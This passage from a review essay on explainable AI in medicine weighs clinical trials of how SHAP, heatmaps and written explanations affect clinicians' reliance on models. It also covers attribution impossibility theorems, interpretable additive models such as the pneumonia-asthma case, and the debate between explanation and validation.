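A surgeon who plans to order 4 units of blood, sees advice to order 2 and settles on 3 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. The averages were:

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
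|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The clinical interpretation clearly made the advice more acceptable. It's less clear why, since the third format also contained the most information and nobody saw the clinical interpretation without SHAP. The effect varied between departments. In emergency medicine the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83, while in surgical departments the change from 0.48 to 0.58 was not significant.

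None of these measures shows whether the patients would have received the right amount of blood. If 4 units was correct, the surgeon who accepted the advice and moved to 3 made a worse decision. Faculty members gave the bare result a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.51 for residents, but both groups reached 0.73 with the full explanation. Acceptance alone doesn't show whether the explanation removed justified caution among these senior doctors or helped them use good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

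Telling clinicians how accurate a model is might also raise their acceptance of its advice nearly as much as explaining the advice does. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants agreed with 42% of the advice from the Centor score, a short clinical checklist. They agreed with 63% of an AI model's advice when they saw the contribution of each input, and with 76% when they saw examples. A third group saw figures on the model's performance instead and agreed with about 69% of its advice, which was not significantly different from the rate in the group that saw examples.

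Clinicians' stated trust often depends on how plausible they find an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, which compared SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors, many clinicians felt that SHAP matched their clinical experience. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic, who liked attributions that resembled their own reasoning. These psychologists had limited trust in the model. They would rely on it for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview, and they wanted continuing data on its performance.

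### When the model is biased

A larger trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), tested how accurately 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. AI models rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some ratings came from a standard model and others from models deliberately given a systematic bias, such as favouring pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations: heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

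| | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations recovered only about 2 of those points, and that gain was not statistically significant. Even if the true gain were 7.2 points, the top of the confidence interval, clinicians would still have been less accurate than with no model. This is strong evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard, at least when the explanation is a heatmap and the clinician has had little practice with it.

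Later work suggests that explanations may add little even when the model is good. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as being at low risk of bias.

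Some results are positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust in line with the AI's competence. One of the 11 varied whether the advice was correct, and found that explanations helped clinicians accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones. This direct evidence of appropriate reliance shows that Jabbour and colleagues' result does not apply to every explanation. But three of the 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

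### How individual sonographers responded

An average can hide clinicians whose decisions got worse. Nicolson and colleagues measured all four outcomes in ten clinicians, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated how far a pregnancy had progressed from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head. They first worked alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of training images. (The model makes its estimates from these comparisons, so this was not a post-hoc explanation.)

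| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimate made a large difference, but none of the changes after the explanation was significant. Nicolson and colleagues tested the error as if different people had taken part in the two stages. Analysing each clinician's own change instead gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The explanation could therefore have had a useful effect that a study of ten people was too small to detect.

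With explanations, six of the ten clinicians made smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second clinician reported that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm and stop revealing its predictions, and their errors grew by 4.4 days on average. Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so the explanations could hardly have increased their reliance on it.

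Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on prescribing, in which doctors' ratings of usefulness did not predict how much explanations influenced them. But the clinicians gave these ratings only after the final stage. Nothing measured beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used this information to decide who should see explanations. Some of the variation may also be chance, because nobody repeated the task without an explanation, and so the study could not measure how much a person's error changes from one session to the next.

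The study's measure of appropriate reliance compares the model's error on each image with the error in the clinician's first estimate. If the model was closer to the truth, the clinician should have moved towards it, and otherwise they should not have. This avoids having to decide how small an error counts as "correct". However, a clinician who copies a good model without thinking will score well. If the model is closer on 80% of images, copying it every time scores 80%, higher than these clinicians managed.

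When the sonographers saw explanations, they under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so they would have done better by following it more often, whereas the clinicians who saw Jabbour and colleagues' biased model needed to follow it less. The task was also unusual for the sonographers, who normally estimate gestational age by measuring the fetus and are not trained to judge it by eye.

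### Skin diagnosis with and without an explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared several kinds of explanation in a much larger group of 153 primary care physicians. Each physician was asked to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs, listing up to three possibilities. The AI was correct in about 79% of cases. Physicians saw its prediction and confidence alone, or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

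The study measured accuracy and a form of reliance. The physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. Accuracy rose most, by 25.8 percentage points, for those who saw the prediction alone, and least, by 17.7 points, for those who also saw a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with no explanation.

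That describes the averages correctly, but the preprint's evidence for a real difference is weak. Each format appeared either before or after the physician's own first diagnosis, so the study had eight versions with about 19 physicians in each. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding a written explanation runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better. These results give no reason to think that explanations improved the physicians' accuracy, but they do not establish that it fell because of them.

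The one benefit of written explanations was that physicians who saw them were better at knowing when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful can ask for a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues also report that wrong AI advice had almost no effect on physicians' accuracy, and conclude that their expertise protected them. This is hard to judge because the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with. If they would have been right about only 11.5% of those cases without the advice, their accuracy could not have fallen by more than 11.5 points. The physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Their first choice was right about 33% of the time overall, so it was right in at most about 42% of the cases in which the AI was right. Their accuracy rose more,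 from 16.1% to about 60%, when all three of their diagnoses counted, so many probably listed the AI's suggestion below their own.

The measure of reliance has a similar problem because it can count low accuracy as deference. The study calls participants "deferential" if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. At an accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who ignored the AI would still get two such cases wrong 78% of the time and be classed as deferential. This may partly explain why the deferential physicians had also been less accurate without AI. Medical students were more deferential than physicians on the same task, which fits the idea that expertise protects against deference, but that comparison uses the same measure.

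Whether physicians see the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis may also matter. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

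The clearest results came from 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Their changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. On average, people did better with the explanation than with the prediction alone, but only because the AI was right on about 10 of every 12 images. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, people would have done better with the prediction alone.

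### From images to risk scores

A doctor who sees a heatmap on a photograph of skin can look at the highlighted patch and judge whether it is abnormal. With a risk score, clinicians can confirm that the patient's oxygen is low, but they can't check the predicted transfer to intensive care because it hasn't happened yet. If clinicians resist bad advice by inspecting the image, they may therefore be less able to resist it when it comes from a risk score. However, most clinicians are more familiar with a list of vital signs than with a heatmap, and none of those in Nicolson and colleagues' study had used heatmaps to analyse images before.

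The AI in the skin study was also right more often, in about five cases out of six for the public and nearly as often for physicians, whereas most of eCARTv5's warnings in Edelson and colleagues' study were false alarms. An explanation that made staff accept every warning more readily would mostly make them respond to more false alarms. Each mistake might do less harm, since an alert usually leads to a bedside check and not directly to a diagnosis or treatment, but unnecessary checks still take time from other patients.

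An alert also often reaches a nurse before she has formed her own view of the patient, as in the version of the skin study where the AI's advice came first. Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. That would be difficult with alerts on a ward, but easier with a readmission score that a doctor consults at discharge.

Of these experiments, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* comes closest to the use of a clinical risk model. Physicians estimated critically ill patients' chances of survival, and the system's advice influenced them significantly, but they gave it no more weight when it came with an explanation. This agrees with the imaging studies in which the prediction influenced clinicians more than the explanation did. It conflicts with the blood-product experiment, where explanations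 raised acceptance, so the effect probably depends on the task and on what the explanation contains. The survival result concerns acceptance, so it does not show whether explanations helped physicians reject bad estimates.

### Conflicting explanations of correct alerts

A hospital that combined explanation methods would sometimes show clinicians conflicting explanations, as SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition did on the Australian ward data. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how they would respond. The interviews measured stated trust and intentions, not actual decisions.

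The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts an early warning alert up to eight hours ahead. They also saw the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alert, but the second method's three factors did not include it. For the other patient, both methods included the sign that triggered the alert but ranked it differently. The predictions were correct for both patients.

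The disagreement between explanations mostly did not trouble the clinicians. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, because the researchers counted only who brought up a theme. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. Three clinicians noted that different explanations can lead to the same decision. This attitude is sensible for an alert meant mainly to bring someone to the bedside, but would be less so if the explanation determined the treatment. One senior doctor would trust the system to list patients to see but not to choose a drug or dose.

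Three clinicians, however, worried that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one of them felt that information out of context could make a doctor less certain. Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. A senior doctor judged one method's explanation by its plausibility, preferring it because it "fits with my ground truth". If clinicians resolve disagreements this way, a second method gives them another chance to find an explanation that matches what they already believe.

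The clinicians also wanted explanations to focus on physiological trends. A senior nurse said that including length of stay adds little because staff already know that longer stays carry more risk. Many of the SHAP explanations in Brankovic and colleagues' study began with length of stay, so these clinicians would have had little use for them, even if the explanations were faithful to the model.

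Because every prediction in the scenarios was correct, the only mistake open to the clinicians was to reject a good alert. The interviews therefore cannot show whether conflicting explanations would help them recognise a bad one. Suppose a ward gets 100 alerts, of which 17 are real, and the explanations conflict more often for false alarms:

| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
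| Explanations agree | 12 | 33 | 27% |
| Explanations conflict | 5 | 50 | 9% |

On this ward, a nurse who ignored conflicts between explanations would lose useful information, because an alert with matching explanations is three times as likely to be real. If conflicts were equally common for real and false alerts, she would be right to ignore them. Rahman and colleagues' scenarios correspond only to the "Real" column, so they cannot distinguish these two situations.

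The clinicians' tolerance also depended on accuracy. Rahman and colleagues report that the clinicians thought too many false positives would erode trust in the system and cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts. A nurse reading an alert does not yet know whether it is correct, so she can prioritize the prediction over the explanation only if she has good evidence of how often the model is right on her ward.

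## The argument that no single method is enough

Mesinovic and colleagues recommend combining external validation with robust explanation, through interpretable models or post-hoc methods. Because every kind of method has limitations, they say developers should select several with care and integrate them. They want validation to cover varied groups of patients, divided by socioeconomic position and other illnesses, and warn that validating a model on patients very similar to those it was trained on may add little trust and reveal little about fairness.

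Their survey contains two different reasons for using several methods. Different methods can supply different parts of an understanding, and comparing methods can show whether their explanations are consistent. These reasons pull in opposite directions, because methods that answer different questions have no reason to agree. SHAP and Anchors give the ward patient different explanations, and both are right. Agreement between related methods is also weak evidence that either is correct, as the comparisons on patient records showed. The stronger case therefore rests on the first reason, and it has four premises:

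1. Each explanation method answers one limited question.
2. No method is faithful for every model and every patient.
3. Trust and fairness in medicine require answers to several questions.
4. Using several methods supplies what any one of them lacks.

Premises 1 and 3 alone show that no single method is enough. Premise 2 adds that a method can fail to answer even the question it was designed for. Premise 4 doesn't follow from the others, because several methods could all leave the same question unanswered. For example, no set of explanations would have revealed that the algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues studied was predicting the wrong outcome.

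Premise 1 also needs a small correction, because a user can answer several questions with one method by changing its settings, such as the reference group in SHAP. A hospital needs to count its questions, and the number of methods matters only if it can't answer them all with one.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Two sets of theorems support premise 2. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model g to the risk model f over some neighbourhood of the patient. They then proved a "no free lunch" theorem about such fits. Let ℓ be a measure of error that is zero only when g and f match. The distance from f to the whole class G of simple models is

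d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

which is the worst error of the best simple model. According to the theorem, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d(f, G). The proof is short. No simple model keeps its error below d(f, G) for every patient, so each explanation has at least one patient for whom it is that far off, and any neighbourhood containing that patient will do.

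On the ward, the best linear imitation of the model is off by at most 7.5 percentage points, so d(f, G) is 7.5. The narrow LIME fit, −25 + 35·O + 35·R + 25·L, matches the model exactly for patients with all three inputs or any two of them. For a patient with none, it gives −25% when the model predicts 5%, an error of 30 points.

The theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that is right wherever a doctor needs it. The narrow fit is correct for six of the eight kinds of patient and fails only when oxygen and breathing are both normal. That failure doesn't matter to a doctor who wants to know what a single change would do for this patient. Han and colleagues conclude that nobody can name a best explanation without first specifying the neighbourhood, and that the neighbourhood then determines the choice. This is a reason to choose one method carefully, and to use several only when the user needs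 to know about several neighbourhoods.

If the risk model itself belongs to the simple class, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case as a test, since a linear explanation of a linear model should recover the model. They tried it on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy in different countries. Plain gradients recovered the regression's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients returned each weight multiplied by the input's value. Han and colleagues count the second result as a failure for continuous inputs, though they recommend LIME and KernelSHAP for yes/no inputs. This seems harsh, because both results describe the model correctly. If a model adds 2 points for every breath per minute, then for a patient at 24 breaths per minute the slope is 2 and the contribution, compared with a value of zero, is 48.

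The neighbourhood also determines which method performs best on a test. Han and colleagues altered the inputs that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best when those inputs were set to zero, and gradients did best when random noise was added to them.

### Two models with the same attributions

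Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that someone who sees only the attributions from SHAP or integrated gradients may do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This applies to inferring what happens when an input changes slightly, whether the model relies on a misleading input, and what a person would have to change to get a different decision. The theorems cover any attribution method that satisfies two of Shapley's axioms, efficiency (also called completeness) and linearity. They assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

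The ward model has a twin that shows how this can happen. The twin has no interaction, and its formula is 5 + 20·O + 20·R + 25·L:

| For the patient with all three inputs | Ward model | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 70% | 70% |
| SHAP values, healthy reference (O, R, L) | 20, 20, 25 | 20, 20, 25 |
| Predicted risk if oxygen were normal | 35% | 50% |
| Would the alert at 40% stop? | Yes | No |

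A nurse who sees the prediction and the SHAP values can't tell which model she has. Any rule she uses to decide whether normal oxygen would stop the alert gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong for one of them. If she answers "yes" at random with probability p, she is right with probability p for the ward model and 1 − p for the twin. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the SHAP values.

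The twin differs from the ward model in its interaction, but even models with a single input can have the same SHAP values and respond differently to the same change. Suppose two models use only the breathing rate. Both predict a 20% risk for a reference patient at 16 breaths a minute and 30% for the patient at 24, so SHAP gives the breathing rate 10 percentage points in both. In one model, the risk rises steadily from 16 to 24 breaths. In the other, it rises to 40% at 20 breaths and then falls steadily. If the patient's breathing slowed to 22, the first prediction would drop to 27.5% and the second would rise to 35%. A SHAP value compares the patient with a reference whose inputs may be very different, so it may give no information about how the prediction responds to small changes.

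The SHAP values divide the gap correctly in all of these models, and the mistake is using them to answer a different question. The theorems also describe the worst case and don't show how often real risk models behave like the second breathing curve.

### What a user can still learn

A linear model doesn't have this problem. If the nurse knew that risk rose in a straight line with breathing rate, 10 points over 8 breaths would mean 1.25 points per breath at every rate. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers more generally how much an explanation teaches a user about a model, given what the user already knew. It concludes that common explanations aren't informative if the user assumes little or nothing about the model, but become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust. On the ward, someone who knows that a model has no interactions can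 reconstruct all eight of its predictions from the baseline and the three SHAP values. The paper also informally conjectures that a model allows useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple.

That conjecture is awkward for post-hoc methods, since people most want explanations for complex models. But it also suggests that developers could constrain the model so that predicted risk never falls as breathing gets faster. The model then can't contain the second curve, and users can safely infer more from an attribution.

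Bilodeau and colleagues propose a more direct solution: defining the task and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To learn whether normal oxygen would stop the alert, a developer changes the oxygen value and runs the ward model once. Checking each input of eCARTv5 this way would take 97 runs. As with marginal removal, the altered inputs may describe an impossible patient, but the developer at least gets an answer to the nurse's question.

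A second method helps only if it provides information the first one lacks. If LIME's neighbourhood covers all eight kinds of patient equally, its coefficients are 20, 20 and 25 for both the ward model and its twin, so the nurse would learn nothing more about the alert by adding it to SHAP. The local R² would differ, though, at 86% for the ward model and 100% for the twin, if the software displayed it. The narrow LIME fit does separate the models, with coefficients of 35, 35 and 25 for the ward model and 20, 20 and 25 for the twin, because it describes single changes to this patient. A nurse who only wants to know about those changes doesn't need SHAP.

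Rankings face a separate limit when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose a hospital retrains its model every year, and one year's model relies on systolic pressure while the next relies on mean pressure. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to swap the two inputs, so a stable ranking, which keeps the same order, is unfaithful to one of the models. The hospital can avoid both problems only by not ranking one pressure above the other, which leaves the ranking incomplete. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs overlap like this, and they checked the proof by computer. They propose averaging SHAP values over many models. The result matters most to researchers who want to rank the risk factors for a disease. A hospital that asks only about the model it uses does not need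 stability across models.

Some claims call for several methods. Elangovan and Ting compared how much the heatmaps for three chest X-ray networks changed during the last stage of training. With one heatmap method, InceptionV3's explanations were more stable than DenseNet201's (an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70). With another, the order reversed (0.64 against 0.69). Someone who had used only the first method would have reported that InceptionV3 had the more stable explanations, without knowing that the result depended on the method. Elangovan and Ting conclude that researchers should either test such claims with several methods or limit them to the method they used. Limiting the claim takes less work and is often enough for a hospital with one defined question.

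### Building a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding the problem by building interpretable models from the start. Her best-known argument is that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

This shows only that an explanation must leave something out, not that it must be wrong. The Anchors rule "low oxygen and fast breathing guarantee an alert" is true of the ward model, though it describes only part of what the model does. Rudin's objection is stronger against surrogates that claim to imitate a model everywhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and the user doesn't know which ones.

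Her practical objections are harder to answer. A team that explains a complex model has to troubleshoot two models instead of one. Doctors often know facts that are missing from the record, and a readable score lets them check whether those facts are already counted. More inputs also mean more chances for data-entry errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, is just as accurate.

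A hospital has better options than three rules. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, and a later version adds a limited number of pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted risk, and g converts it to a convenient scale, such as log-odds. Each fⱼ can be plotted as a curve, and each fᵢⱼ as a heatmap of two inputs. The ward model has this form, with three single-input terms and one two-input term. A doctor would learn more from seeing these four terms than from any SHAP chart, which has to split the 30-point interaction between low oxygen and fast breathing.

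### The pneumonia model

The standard example of what a readable model can reveal comes from an American project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's aim of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

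In the asthma case mentioned earlier, another team member's system learned readable rules from the same kind of data, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern arose because patients with asthma received aggressive care, usually in intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that lowered these patients' risk.

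The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct for this, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without those patients, but they worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could see its weight for asthma and change it.

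Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to 14,199 patients from the project, 10.9% of whom had died. It had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, so a doctor could inspect the whole model in 56 charts. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. A developer can delete the asthma chart, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other charts. The charts also revealed oddities in the data, such as a heart rate of zero recorded for 91% of patients, which was a code for "normal or not measured".

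A SHAP plot of a neural network might also have revealed the asthma effect. But the additive model's charts make up its entire calculation, so someone who has checked all of them has not missed an interaction. The developer can also correct the additive model by editing a chart, whereas editing a SHAP plot does not change the neural network.

Accuracy is the usual objection. Caruana and colleagues compared AUROCs on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting readmission within 30 days:

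| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | **0.858** | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | **0.784** |

On these two tasks, the additive model with pairwise interactions lost almost no accuracy. Rudin goes further and calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, performance varied by at most 1% across algorithms, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and cleaning the data.

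This evidence is encouraging but thin. The table comes from researchers who helped to develop these additive models, covers only two tasks, and dates from 2015, so it doesn't include newer tree software. The gap of 0.09 between neural networks and logistic regression in the 1990s also shows that some readable models can be much worse. For ward deterioration, the useful test would compare eCARTv5 with an additive model that has the same 97 inputs. Until a developer makes this comparison, the claim that accuracy requires the complex model is an assumption. Mesinovic and colleagues largely agree. They find the benefits of opaque deep learning unconvincing and ask researchers to check whether a simpler model would perform as well.

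But readable models do not remove the need for other evidence. Carriero and colleagues point out that people misread regression coefficients as causes just as easily as they misread SHAP values. Mesinovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which a clear model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the detail overloaded them. A hospital can read every term of a model without learning whether the model misses more deteriorations in one ethnic group than in another. Rudin's proposal removes the doubt in premise 2 for the models it covers, but most of premise 3 still holds. Companies profit from keeping models secret, as Rudin observes, so the proposal is also of limited use to a hospital that has to buy its model.

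### Validating the model instead

Another response is to focus more on testing whether a model works than on explaining how. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They consider rigorous internal and external validation a more direct way to achieve those goals, and caution against requiring a model to be explainable before it can be used.

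Mesinovic and colleagues repeat a precedent from medicine: doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without knowing how it worked. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues also supports Ghassemi's side. Clinicians became less accurate when they used a biased model, and heatmaps recovered little of that loss. A developer could have found one of the biases before any clinician saw the model by checking its predictions separately for patients aged 80 or over.

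The pneumonia case is the strongest evidence against relying on validation alone. Imagine a hospital with 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma and go straight to intensive care. Suppose that 20% of the patients with asthma would die if the hospital treated them at home:

| | Deaths under usual care | Original model predicts | Repaired model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with asthma | 5 (5%) | 5% | 20% |
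| 900 patients without asthma | 99 (11%) | 11% | 11% |

On these records the original model is perfectly calibrated, and the repaired one predicts four times as many deaths among patients with asthma as occurred. External validation would produce the same result at every hospital that sends such patients to intensive care. Yet if doctors used the original model to decide whom to send home, they would choose the patients with asthma first, and 20 of them would die instead of 5. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the original project, likewise reports that the neural network's high accuracy on test data was not enough to justify confidence in it.

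Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model right for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under usual care, but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Validation on past records answers the insurer's question, but not the doctor's, which is what would happen if the model changed the care. The comparison with paracetamol fails because a drug trial tests what happens when patients take the drug, while validation on records tests predictions that nobody has acted on. A trial in which the pneumonia model decided who went home would have exposed the fault, but some patients with asthma might have died.

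Explanation was not enough by itself either. The rule prompted someone to ask about asthma, and doctors who knew how their hospitals treated patients with asthma answered the question. A team that had asked at the start which patients get unusual care might have found the problem without any model.

Validation also describes a model's performance on average. A nurse can learn from it that about one alert in six is real, but not whether a particular alert comes from a probe that has slipped off the patient's finger. If the explanation for that alert lists low oxygen first, she knows to check the probe. This modest use of a local explanation requires little trust in it, because she can see for herself whether the probe has slipped.

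Few hospitals can choose between an explained model and a thoroughly validated one. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals carry out external validation. This is mainly an argument for doing more external validation. A SHAP chart costs far less than a study in several hospitals, so a developer may be tempted to offer the chart instead. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* lists predictive discrimination, plausibility, faithfulness, users' comprehension and benefit to patients as separate properties. By its standard, evidence of one property should lead researchers to test the others and should never replace those tests.

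### A defence of imperfect explanations

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate how a model works, but argue that clinicians can still benefit from them. They reject the "silver bullet" thesis, their name for the idea that opaque models pose one problem with one solution. Some of the problems are technical, such as describing a whole model or accounting for one output. Others are ethical and concern whether a clinician is justified in accepting an output, whether bias has corrupted it, and how to resolve a conflict between the clinician's judgement and the model's output.

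This is good support for premise 3. It also supports Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, because Hatherley and colleagues accept that information about a model's reliability can justify following it even when nobody understands its reasoning. Both sides want validation and monitoring, but they disagree about what explanations add.

Hatherley and colleagues first claim that explanations give clinicians a functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output would change if the inputs did. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability. The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues limit how far this result can extend. SHAP values can't give a nurse this understanding if the model could be either the ward model or its twin. A counterfactual can, for the change it describes. An attribution can too, if she knows the model is simple.

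Their second claim is that explanations improve decisions. In a study they cite, radiologists who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the model's output. The experts in that research were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, which is what appropriate reliance requires. This shows that explanations can help, but the trials described earlier found small or uncertain effects, and Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance or worsened the combined performance of people and AI. A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations will improve decisions with its own model and staff.

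They also argue that explanations help clinicians justify their decisions, especially alongside "institutional explanations" of who designed the system, what the designers did to avoid bias and how they worked with users. The institutional explanations probably provide most of the justification. A SHAP value of 20 for low oxygen gives a doctor a reason to examine the patient's breathing, but no reason to believe that the risk is 70%.

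Hatherley and colleagues answer the charge that post-hoc explanations can mislead by arguing that human explanations are often biased and overconfident too, yet medicine relies on them. They ask why software should meet a higher standard. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who would ban explanations for being imperfect. But a hospital is usually deciding whether to add an explanation to a prediction that clinicians will see anyway. It needs to know whether they decide better with the explanation than without it, and the fallibility of human explanations doesn't answer that question. Doctors can also question a colleague further about an explanation, which they can't do with a bar chart.

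Finally, Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risks. Developers could make clinicians wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before the advice appears. They could combine several explanations, so that one misleading explanation does less damage. They could also show clinicians several explanations or recommendations to force them to think instead of deferring to the software. This last idea adds a new reason for using several methods, because disagreement between them could itself be useful. However, the intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed mostly said that conflicting explanations would not trouble them, so a second list of inputs might not be enough to make clinicians reconsider.

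The defence succeeds against critics who think an explanation must copy a model's reasoning to be useful, but it gives less support to premise 4. Many of the questions a SHAP chart leaves open are about patients, such as whether the predictions are accurate, whether errors fall more heavily on one group, and what a treatment would do. LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals do not answer those questions either, because they describe the same model. Adding explanation methods can help only when the missing information is about the model.

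### What the law requires

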